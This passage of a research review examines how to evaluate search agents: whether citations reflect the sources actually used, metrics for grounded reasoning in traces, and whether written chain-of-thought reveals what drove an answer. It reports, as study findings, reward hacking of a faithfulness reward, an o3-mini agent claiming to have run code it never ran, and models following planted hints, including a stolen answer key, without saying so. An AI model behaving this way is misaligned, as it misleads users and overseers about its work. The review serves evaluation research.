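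Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a search agent to give correct answers improves its citations. They compared the agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were developed from. The agents were rewarded for their final answers, and R-Search also for steps in its search, but none was rewarded for its citations. All four models received the same prompt and the same five passages. The table gives the attributable rate for the main variant. The first three sets of questions use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

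| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was significantly better than the base model on any of the four. R-Search was worse on all of them, but only the difference on RAGTruth, 3.0 percentage points, was statistically significant. That difference was no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages from other questions, or when they counted citations anywhere in the answer.

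The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 7 points. With a base rate of 14%, a fall of that size would mean that training had halved the problem, so the study could miss smaller improvements. On Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval for Search-R1 runs from 6.9 points better than the base model to 4.2 points worse. Training may therefore have nearly halved the behaviour there, but the data rule out that it came close to eliminating it. RAGTruth has more claims and a lower base rate, so its intervals are much narrower, and they exclude an improvement of even one point for each of the three agents.

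The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the agents differ from the base model both in having had further training and in having trained on search tasks. Khan and Bhuyan note that adding a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning would separate these effects. The format was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to search over several turns but here had to answer at once from passages they had not chosen. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, and the study could test only the answers the models gave.

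### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan say the model already knew the answer in the Joker case, but the probe does not establish this. The article on Ledger was in the context both times, so the model could have taken the name from it each time and then chosen its citation by matching words. In that case, the answer would have come from a source, and the only fault would be in how the model chose its citation.

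In the invented Velden Library run, an agent could fail the probe despite having used the document it cited, or pass without having used it. Suppose an evaluator adds "The Tessel runs through" to document 1, which is about the library. An agent that had read the river's name in document 3 might then cite document 1 and fail. Another agent might have recalled the name from memory but still cite document 3, because that document's wording matches the whole claim, and pass. The attributable rate is therefore not an estimate of how many answers came from memory, and the true share could be higher or lower.

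The probe also doesn't show that the original citations were unfaithful. The model's first citation, to the article on Ledger, may have been correct. Khan and Bhuyan write that about one cited sentence in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. It is safer to conclude only that a few copied words can change about one citation in seven on those questions, and one in eleven on QAMPARI.

An experiment on a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, also suggests that choosing a citation can be partly separate from producing an answer. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question twice, once with a short document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to open a citation bracket. For a question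 about the capital of Uganda, much depended on whether the name "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Changing the activations at that one word in the question, which was identical in both runs, was enough to restore or break the citation. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

We would expect this if the model cited by matching names, and such matching would also explain why planted words work. But Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they cannot say how far the two processes overlap. Their main experiments also used a single document per question, so they lacked the competition between passages that the planting probe depends on.

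A model that moved its citation may simply have been following instructions clumsily. The prompt told the models to answer using only the passages, and part of the answer had been planted in the doctored passage. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves and suggest that checking a sample of the moved citations by hand would help, but they have not done so.

### Altering the facts in the documents

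An evaluator can test whether an answer came from the documents by changing what the documents say. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) choose a year or other number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. A model that gives the false number must have taken it from the passages. If the model repeats the original number, which no passage now contains, they classify the claim as coming from memory. They discard answers that contain neither number.

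In one case, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still wrote 1977, the true year, and cited three of those passages. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated that date. The second answer is wrong, but its citation correctly shows where the model got the date.

Across six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of claims classified as coming from memory ranged from 1.2 to 15.7%. It was 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model in Khan and Bhuyan's study. The four largest models attached citations to 89 to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages, so the citations did little to show which claims came from memory.

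The 8.2% can't be compared directly with Khan and Bhuyan's similar-looking figures for the same model, because the two tests measure different things on different questions. Neither study ran both tests on the same claims, so we don't know whether the citations that move tend to belong to the answers that come from memory. Running both would be an easy way to find out.

Tests that alter documents can give wrong results if the alteration is incomplete. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A model could read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test would wrongly count its answer as coming from memory. Correcting this cut the rate of answers attributed to memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

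The same model was also more likely to keep its original answer when the false year was further from the true one. It did so in 4.6% of cases when the gap was two to five years, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures a sensible refusal to believe an implausible date. A model may have read the true year in the first run and relied on memory only in the second, once the passages no longer made sense. Wallat and colleagues allow for this response in their first prediction, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the original citation was unfaithful.

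A changed answer does not prove that the model used its documents in the original run either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could produce the right number for 220 of the claims without any passages, but it switched to the false number for 191 of these when the passages were edited. This shows that the model follows its documents when they conflict with its memory. In the original run there was no conflict, so the answer could have come from the documents, the model's memory, or both.

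The test also edits all the passages at once, so it can show that the answer came from the passages but not that it came from the cited one. An evaluator could put a different false number in each passage and see which number the answer repeats. However, the passages would then contradict one another, and the model might respond to the contradiction instead.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models did no better than chance at identifying the claims made from memory. They suggest that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary use, where a post-rationalized citation can pass a support check because the page does support the claim, but not this experiment, in which the cited passages contradicted the claims from memory. A competent support check should have detected that a passage gave 1952 and the claim gave 1977.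 The result looks more like a weakness of these entailment models with numbers than proof that no support check could have worked.

### Removing a document

The results of removing a cited document are harder to interpret than those of altering it, even though removal seems simpler. If the answer changes, the document probably had some influence. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the document, or it may have used the document the first time and found the same fact elsewhere the second time, since the fact is often still available in another passage or in the model's memory. Altering the fact everywhere it appears forces the model to choose between the original value and the altered one.

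Abbas and colleagues compared removal with their own test, whose results they treated as correct. They scored each method by how often it would identify the claim from memory when given one claim from memory and one from the passages, so guessing would score 50%. Removing one passage at a time and measuring how much less likely the model's statement became scored between 54 and 67%, depending on the model.

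In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) tested a system built on a 3-billion-parameter model by removing documents one at a time. In their worked example, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The system's citations matched the articles the benchmark lists as evidence, but removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output noticeably.

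The example shows that a list of citations can leave out documents that affected the text, but the count of seven should be treated with caution. The influence score mostly measures how many words of the output change, so a rephrased answer counts as influence even if the answer is still yes. The threshold is normally the median score for that question, so at least half of the documents will usually count as influential whatever the model does. Faizan and Alharthi did not run the removal test on their full set of 7,405 questions, so the example does not show how common the pattern is.

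In an agent that searches repeatedly, a document can also matter by changing what the agent looks for. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter agent on questions that link several facts. They deleted one document the agent had read, kept everything before it, and let the agent continue from there. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent needed her name to know whom to search for, but the final answer rests on a later passage that gives the party.

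In the Velden run, the agent cites only document 3, which is a reasonable source for the statement that the Tessel runs through Corvane. But the agent would not have searched for Corvane without documents 1 and 2. A citation can be faithful for the sentence it accompanies and still leave out most of what the agent relied on.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that 35.7% of the documents their agent read helped the run without helping a separate model answer the question directly. They count a document as helpful to the run if deleting it worsened a combined score for the final answer, the next search and the number of turns. This share is probably too high. The typical deletion changed nothing, and on average deletions slightly improved both the answers and the next searches. If deletions improve runs about as often as they harm them, many of the harmful ones may have made the run worse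 only by chance, because the context changed slightly. The study has no control for this, such as deleting a passage that could not have mattered, so it cannot distinguish documents the agent needed from those whose deletion made the run worse by chance.

### Testing agents that search for themselves

Most of these results come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, given a few fixed passages. Khan and Bhuyan's passages were about 100 tokens long, and none of their models could search. A deep research agent is usually a much larger model that reads whole pages and may cite a hundred of them, so its rate can't be inferred from a rate of 14% in the small setting. Abbas and colleagues found that answers from memory became more common with size within the Qwen family, from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, but they did not test anything larger.

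Planting or altering a document while an agent is running may lead it to search for something else, and the runs with and without the change then differ in many ways. To avoid this, Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded GPT-5.4 as it searched the web to answer everyday questions, changed one feature of the recorded results, and had the model regenerate only the final answer.

The experiment varied how documents were presented. It used pairs of documents that supported the same fact, with one document in each pair rewritten both as continuous prose and as text with headings and lists. The version with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer, while the total number of citations did not rise. A recent commercial model's citations therefore also depend on features other than the facts a document contains. The experiment measured which document the model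 cited, but did not establish which one it relied on.

When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 answers without changing anything, the decision to cite the chosen document flipped in 15% of them. Khan and Bhuyan could assume a control of zero, meaning no change between identical runs, because their models always picked the most likely token. With an agent like GPT-5.4, a planting effect of 14 points would be no larger than the ordinary variation between two runs, so an evaluator would have to measure the control and repeat both conditions many times.

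Freezing the search also prevents an agent from looking for a second source when it notices a stray phrase or an impossible date in a page. An evaluator might want to see whether the agent would do this.

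## Whether each step follows from the evidence retrieved

Evaluators can compare each step of a finished trace with the text the agent had retrieved by that point. This takes less work than planting or altering documents, which requires running the agent again for every change, and it can locate the step at which a run first went wrong.

### Dividing a trace into steps

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, introduced SeekBench, a set of 190 traces with more than 1,800 labelled steps. They divide each trace into turns. A turn contains written reasoning, a search and the evidence it returned, except for the last turn, which contains reasoning and an answer. Three expert annotators gave the parts these labels:

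| Part | What it does | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Combines information, makes a plan, or assesses what is still missing | Whether retrieved text supports its factual content |
| Search | First query, refinement, follow-up or repeat | No label |
| Evidence | No label | Whether it is sufficient, and whether it is clear |

The annotators began with 12 features and reduced them to eight over three rounds, dropping or merging those on which they often disagreed. Their final agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, partly because they had already removed the hardest distinctions. GPT-4.1-mini, which labelled the much larger set of traces behind the main results, reached 0.73 against the human labels. Evaluators can also test a model judge like this on traces with planted errors, as in *Time to REFLECT*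 (2026).

Longer traces are harder to label. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a failed run averages 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, so Claude Opus 4.6 first proposes likely errors and one person then checks them against the trace. That person may overlook errors the model did not propose, and with only one annotator per trace, agreement between annotators cannot be measured. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also has experts verify model-proposed labels, but it divides the trace into spans by meaning. *CRISP* (2026) instead uses an objective rule, counting a step as bearing evidence if the search results include a document that the benchmark lists as evidence for the question. This rule misses any other page that states the same fact.

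### The evidence state

Shao and colleagues combine the two evidence labels into a single number. Q is 1 if the evidence is sufficient and 0 if not, C is 1 if it is clear and 0 if not, and the evidence state is their sum:

E = C + Q

A state of 0 is poor, 1 is partial and 2 is good. A state of 1 covers quite different situations, such as a page that deals clearly with the wrong subject and a set of results that contains the answer but describes two towns called Corvane.

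A larger problem is that the judge receives the search query and the results but not the user's question, so it can only rate whether the evidence is sufficient to answer the query. In the invented Velden Library run, document 1 fully answers the query "Velden Library architect", so it scores 2, even though the agent still needs two more searches to find the river. *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026) instead has its judge rate all the evidence accumulated before each action as absent, partial or sufficient, which suits questions that need several searches.

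### Groundedness

For each trace, Shao and colleagues divide the number of grounded reasoning steps by the number of reasoning steps. An agent's score is the average over its traces:

groundedness = mean over traces of (grounded reasoning steps / all reasoning steps)

A step counts as grounded only if retrieved text supports every factual claim in it. Steps 2, 3 and 4 of the Velden run qualify. Step 1, "The architect's name comes first", does not, because a step that contains only a plan counts as ungrounded under the judge's instructions. The run therefore scores 3/4, or 0.75, although nothing is wrong with it. A faultless run with one search and two reasoning steps would score 0.5, so the measure favours long runs.

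The main results cover 28,493 traces, containing 283,950 steps, from seven question sets. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model with worked examples in its prompt (the "few-shot" version), and four search agents trained by reinforcement learning: ASearcher, Search-R1, ReSearch and DeepResearcher. The few-shot version had the highest groundedness, 0.27, and Search-R1 scored 0.08. Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning fails to teach grounded reasoning.

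The scores by type of step suggest a different reading. Search-R1 scored 0.63 for grounding on steps that combined information from its results, while every agent scored below 0.2 on planning steps. Since Search-R1's overall score was only 0.08, it must rarely have combined information, perhaps in one step in eight at most. The worked examples may simply have led the few-shot version to restate its findings more often. Excluding steps that make no factual claim would give a fairer comparison.

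One of the paper's cases also shows how hard the labelling is. ReSearch was asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5, and found a page saying that Jack Dee won the first series in 2001. It then wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched further and answered "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues treat the page as conclusive and the extra searches as unsound. But Channel 5 took over the programme only in 2011, so the agent had good reason to check. The answer that counted as correct is probably wrong for the same reason.

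### Recovery

Recovery is meant to capture whether an agent finds good evidence after a poor start. Shao and colleagues define a trace's recovery turn as the earliest turn t that meets either of two conditions:

recovery turn = the smallest t for which E = 2 at turn t, or the final answer is correct

The recovery function at turn t is the share of traces whose recovery turn is t or earlier. But the correctness of the final answer does not depend on t, so a correct answer satisfies the recovery condition from turn 1, however long the agent took to reach it. Four invented runs illustrate this. The third column counts a correct answer only from the turn in which the agent gives it, which is presumably the intended definition.

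| Run | First good evidence | Recovery turn, probably intended | Recovery turn, as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong answer | Turn 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, right answer in turn 4 | Turn 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C, right answer in turn 4 | Never | 4 | 1 |
| D, wrong answer | Never | Never | Never |

The recovery function should be 0 at turn 1 and 1/4 at turn 2, but the formula gives 2/4 and 3/4. With the formula as written, an agent's recovery score can never be lower than its accuracy. Shao and colleagues found that ASearcher, the most accurate agent, recovered best, and that DeepResearcher, the least accurate of the trained agents, recovered worst. They take this as a sign that good recovery improves answers, but the formula alone would produce some of that pattern. Their text describes the plotted curves as the probability of reaching good evidence, so the curves may leave out the second condition. Either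 way, a run whose first search succeeds counts as recovered, even though it had nothing to recover from.

They also examined which queries agents made before moving from poor evidence to better evidence. Refined and follow-up queries led to better evidence fastest. Repeating the previous query hardly helped, as one would expect when the same query returns much the same results.

Newer work measures progress with documents that people have verified as relevant. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) followed seven research agents and found that each round of searching brought in fewer new relevant documents, until most agents found none after several rounds. Only two kept improving gradually.

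### Calibration

Calibration here means answering when the evidence is good and holding back when it is not. The ideal policy π answers whenever E = 2 and never otherwise, so π(2) = 1 and π(0) = π(1) = 0. The calibration error of a trace weights the gap between the agent's behaviour and this policy by how often each evidence state occurs:

calibration error = Σ P(E = k) · |P(answer | E = k) − π(k)|, summed over k = 0, 1, 2

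The agent retrieves nothing in the last turn of a run, so calculating the error requires a convention for that turn's evidence state. Suppose that each turn's state describes the evidence available when the turn begins. If the evidence is judged against the user's question, the states in the Velden run are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The agent answers in the last turn, the only one with good evidence, so the error is 0. If the evidence is judged against the search queries, as in SeekBench, the states are 0, 2, 2 and 2. The agent answers in only one of the three turns with good evidence, so the error is 3/4 · |1/3 − 1| = 0.5. In that case, the ideal policy would have been to answer as soon as the agent knew the architect's name.

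| Agent | Answer score (F1) | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but never answered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.5% | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Few-shot version | 36.0% | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 38.3% | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| Search-R1 | 39.3% | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |
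| ASearcher | 39.8% | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |

The trained agents answered without good evidence much less often than the base model, which is the clearest benefit of training in the study. The drawback was that Search-R1 failed to answer in many runs where it had good evidence. The calibration errors barely differ and probably reflect the query problem more than the agents' judgement, because an agent that needs three searches is right to continue after two good results. A run has several turns and at most one answer, which lowers the share of turns with good evidence in which an agent answers. Shao and colleagues call Search-R1 conservative because its share was only 8.5%.

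The ideal policy also never answers from memory. An agent that searched for Corvane's river without success and then correctly recalled the Tessel would count as overconfident, even if it told the user that it was relying on memory. Shao and colleagues reduced this problem by removing questions that agents had answered correctly without searching. On the remaining questions, 31.6% of the trained agents' answers with good evidence were correct, compared with 8.4% of those without support. That gap is partly due to the filter, which removed questions that agents could answer from memory. The policy is reasonable when the user wants a source for every answer, but on ordinary questions it would penalize correct answers.

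### Comparing neighbouring parts of a trace

Zhou and colleagues' three checks cover the links between adjacent parts of a trace. A language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks the links from reasoning to search and from retrieved text to reasoning. For the link from reasoning to answer, a program looks for the answer's words in the last block of reasoning, and an entailment model tests whether the answer follows. The table shows results on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles.

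| Agent | Exact match | Reasoning to search | Retrieved text to reasoning | Reasoning to answer (words) | Reasoning to answer (entailment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 | 0.461 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 | 0.022 |
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 | 0.813 |
| DeSA-7B | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 | 0.378 |

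Search-R1's reasoning took account of the retrieved text in only 56% of cases, and the best agent in the study did so in 59%. DeSA-7B was nearly as accurate as Search-R1 but scored far lower on every check, so accuracy does not reliably indicate how well the parts of a trace fit together.

In one trace, Search-R1 had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The retrieved text named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of Walter Sachs, a partner at Goldman Sachs. The agent wrote that there was no information about her husband, then answered "partner", her son's position.

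An agent that makes no reasoning errors can also score low if it doesn't comment on its search results. The version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct format often went straight from one search to the next without doing so. Zhou and colleagues define the second check as requiring a valid summary or deduction, but they instruct the judge to check only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so reasoning that misread a document could pass.

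The two measures of the third check often disagree. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the word match gives 0.808 and the entailment model 0.583. Zhou and colleagues explain that the entailment model often rejects sound pairs because the answers are so short. A bare "Tessel" is not a statement, so nothing strictly entails it. They therefore adopted the word match, although it would also accept "It cannot be the Tessel" as support for the answer "Tessel". Their explanation doesn't fit every agent. For DeSA-3B on the same questions, the entailment model gave the higher score, 0.726 against 0.452, and the two measures agreed no more often than they would by chance. The ranking of the agents could therefore depend on which measure an evaluator reports.

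### Rewarding the checks

Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with some of these checks in its reward. In the full version, the reward is

R = exact match + 0.05 · (retrieved text to reasoning) + 0.02 · (reasoning to answer)

The researchers left out the reasoning-to-search check because agents already did well on it. A 14-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts, scored the link from retrieved text to reasoning. The table compares ordinary Search-R1 with a version whose only additional reward was this score.

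| Questions | Retrieved text to reasoning, before and after | Exact match, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.762 → 0.933 | 0.482 → 0.486 |
| TriviaQA | 0.745 → 0.821 | 0.641 → 0.650 |
| PopQA | 0.695 → 0.819 | 0.450 → 0.463 |
| HotpotQA | 0.614 → 0.718 | 0.437 → 0.445 |
| 2Wiki | 0.349 → 0.354 | 0.381 → 0.423 |
| MuSiQue | 0.442 → 0.490 | 0.201 → 0.206 |
| Bamboogle | 0.651 → 0.744 | 0.425 → 0.456 |
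| Average | 0.608 → 0.697 | 0.431 → 0.447 |

Average accuracy and the average score on the check both rose, but the results for individual datasets give little support for Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that more faithful reasoning leads to better answers. The check score rose most on Natural Questions, where accuracy rose least, and hardly changed on 2Wiki, where accuracy rose most. It is safer to conclude only that the extra reward did not harm accuracy.

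It is also unclear how much the reasoning improved, because the model that gave the rewards also scored the trained agents. Its judgements had matched a human annotator's on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from agents that had never trained against it. Training could push an agent towards the kinds of text that the model misjudges. Something like this happened when Zhou and colleagues applied the reward from the start of training instead of phasing it in after the first pass through the data. The score on the check rose further, to 0.766, while accuracy fell back to 0.433. They call this reward hacking.

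*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a related failure. It rewarded a model for depending on its written reasoning, measured by disturbing the reasoning and observing the effect. Neither this measure nor the other tests of faithfulness improved. The paper's explanation is that such a reward can favour a model that depends on having some reasoning, whatever it contains.

A high score on a rewarded check is good evidence that the agent satisfies the check, but weaker evidence that it has the property the check is meant to measure. Measures outside the reward are more informative. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the match between reasoning and answer rose from 0.808 to 0.869 though it was not rewarded, while the link from reasoning to search stayed almost the same. A better test would have people, or a judge from a different source, label new traces from the trained agent.

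### Errors across a research run

A deep research agent can make mistakes that none of these checks covers, such as forgetting part of the request. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, sort errors across the full run into four types, which they call hallucinations:

- Grounding errors are claims that no retrieved source supports (fabrication), or that the cited source does not support although another may (misattribution).
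- Noise-induced errors occur when the agent has retrieved relevant text but makes little use of it.
- Intent errors are actions that depart from the request, or conditions in the request that no action addresses.
- Propagation errors are actions that build on an earlier unsupported claim.

Their software splits the request into conditions, the plans into actions, and the summaries and report into claims. It then checks each claim against the retrieved pages and each action against the request and the earlier steps. They tested six agents on 100 tasks.

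| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected conditions | Actions off the request | Actions built on earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible | not visible | not visible |
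| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

These rates do not describe ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the tasks for being the questions on which two other agents had made the most errors, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. The comparison between types is more useful. Agents rarely did something unrelated to the request, but most of them often failed to address part of it.

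For most agents, the first error in runs that ended with a wrong short answer was often a fabrication in an intermediate summary. Zhan and colleagues also describe a "domino effect", in which early errors lead to later ones. In Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57% of the errors that seemed to lead to others occurred in the first third of the run. But an error has to come before the errors it leads to, so such errors would tend to be early anyway. The method also links two unsupported claims when one entails the other, which can happen because the agent repeated itself. To show that the first error caused the later ones, an evaluator would have to correct it and let the run continue.

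The noise score has a similar weakness. It groups similar extracts into clusters, ranks the clusters by relevance, and gives each ignored cluster a penalty:

penalty = size × number of lower-ranked clusters used / rank

If an agent ignores the second-ranked cluster, which contains three extracts, but uses four lower-ranked clusters, the penalty is 3 · 4 / 2 = 6. The software divides the total penalty by an estimate of the largest possible total. Among highly relevant clusters, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones, which Zhan and colleagues interpret as a preference for repeated information. However, a cluster counts as used if the agent used any extract in it, so a large cluster has more chances to be counted. If agents ignored each extract independently with a probability of 0.84, they would ignore both extracts in a cluster of two 0.84² = 71% of the time, without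 any preference for repeated information.

Two annotators checked the software on 20 further traces containing about 8,800 items and agreed with a kappa of 0.83. Over three rounds of revision, the share of items with discrepancies fell from 71% to about 4%. The revisions were apparently made and tested on the same 20 traces, so the error rate on new ones is probably higher. The commercial agents' traces are also incomplete, because Zhan and colleagues reconstructed them from what the web interfaces display. For OpenAI's agent, the display includes a second model's summary of the reasoning, which may introduce errors.

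### Checking that the agent followed a procedure

In some settings, how an agent reaches an answer matters as much as the answer. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, therefore write a checklist for each task. A language-model judge reads the full trace, including the tool calls, and answers yes or no to each item. The compliance score is the share of items answered yes, and a weighted version counts some items more heavily.

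In one task, the agent must find the total points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in the race after the one in which Kimi Räikkönen said "leave me alone, I know what I'm doing!" The task is scored on 12 items, including whether the agent searched for that race, looked up the season's calendar, identified the five drivers who count and used a code tool to add up their points. An agent running on GPT-4.1 answered correctly and met every item except using the code tool, because it added the points itself. It scored 84 on the weighted measure. With GPT-4.1-mini, the agent picked the wrong drivers and gave a wrong answer, but scored 97. Both met 11 of the 12 items, so each would have scored 92 without the weights. The weighting deliberately penalizes skipped tools more than faulty reasoning, so the score reflects its designers' view of the risks.

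The checklist exposed more serious behaviour in the agent running on o3-mini, which scored 25. It skipped the calendar, made up the next race and reported running code that it had not run. A judge that reads the record of tool calls can detect a calculation that never took place, which is hard to do from the reasoning alone.

| Model | Weighted compliance, new tasks | Correct, new tasks | Weighted compliance, existing tasks | Correct, existing tasks |
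|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 4 of 5 | 82.6 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.6 | 3 of 5 | 70.2 | 5 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 39.7 | 2 of 5 | 44.3 | 6 of 15 |

On the existing tasks, o3-mini gave one more correct answer than GPT-4.1-mini despite much lower compliance. So few tasks provide little evidence about the models, but the result does show that accuracy and compliance can diverge. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with human annotators on at least 94% of items. The main drawback is that someone who knows the task has to write each checklist and keep it up to date. A checklist can also penalize sound reasoning that its writer did not foresee.

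### The limit of comparing texts

All these methods compare one piece of text with another, so an agent that recalled the Tessel from memory could write the same trace and earn the same scores without using its documents. An agent can also use its documents without writing about them, as the version of Search-R1 with a format reward seems to have done. On Natural Questions, it gave an exact match for 48.8% of questions, compared with 29.7% for a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, so the retrieved documents very probably contributed to many of its answers. Yet its reasoning took account of them in only 24% of cases, according to the judge.

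Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method locates errors in the agent's workflow but does not identify their causes inside the model. *GroundEval* (2026) scores only what an outside observer can verify, such as whether the agent had access to the evidence it needed. It does not use written reasoning, because that reasoning may not reflect the model's real process. A record of actions can prove that an agent opened a document, but not that the document or the agent's written reasoning about it changed the answer.

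## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

To test whether an agent's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, researchers add a cue to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it, edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or read the model's activations while it writes. This matters because many researchers treat written reasoning as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model. Most of the experiments use multiple-choice questions and models that cannot search, which limits how far the results apply to retrieval-augmented agents.

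### Cue tests

In a cue test, a model answers the same question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, the hint presumably caused the change, and the evaluator checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and found that models followed such hints without mentioning them.

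Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, applied the method to models trained to reason at length. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The study was done at Anthropic, which noted that the traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers does not explain the omissions.

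*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint. The questions included 300 from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. One kind of hint only reordered the options, so Young left it out of the main analysis. With the other five, the models switched to the hinted wrong answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

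Young's rates are higher than Chen and colleagues', possibly because Young's hints were more explicit. Young ran each plain question only once, so a few of the 10,276 switches may not have been caused by the hint.

All of Young's hints were wrong, and models may treat helpful hints differently. In a study Young cites, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A helpful hint's influence is also harder to establish, because the model may be able to justify the answer without it.

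A cue test can show that the written reasoning left out something that changed the answer, but reasoning that mentions the cue may still be inaccurate in other respects.

### Mention and dependence

The same traces can produce very different rates, depending on what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared several classifiers on the 10,276 cases. One of the two main classifiers, a two-stage pipeline, accepts any trace whose reasoning contains a phrase such as "the professor suggested" and leaves the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The other, the Claude Sonnet 4 judge, accepts a trace only if the reasoning appears to depend on the hint.

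| Hint | What the model is told | Changed answers | Acknowledged, pipeline | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
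| Unethical | A stolen answer key gives this option | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

For the professor hint, the pipeline accepted 883 traces that the Sonnet judge rejected, and the judge accepted only two that the pipeline rejected. A trace might note that the professor favours C, work through every option and conclude that C fits best. It mentions the hint but presents the choice as the model's own. Since the model had chosen another option in the run without the hint, the hint probably determined the answer, but a reader of the trace would not learn this. The judge's stricter standard is therefore closer to causal faithfulness. But the judge has only the text, so it can assess only whether the reasoning reads as if it depended on the hint.

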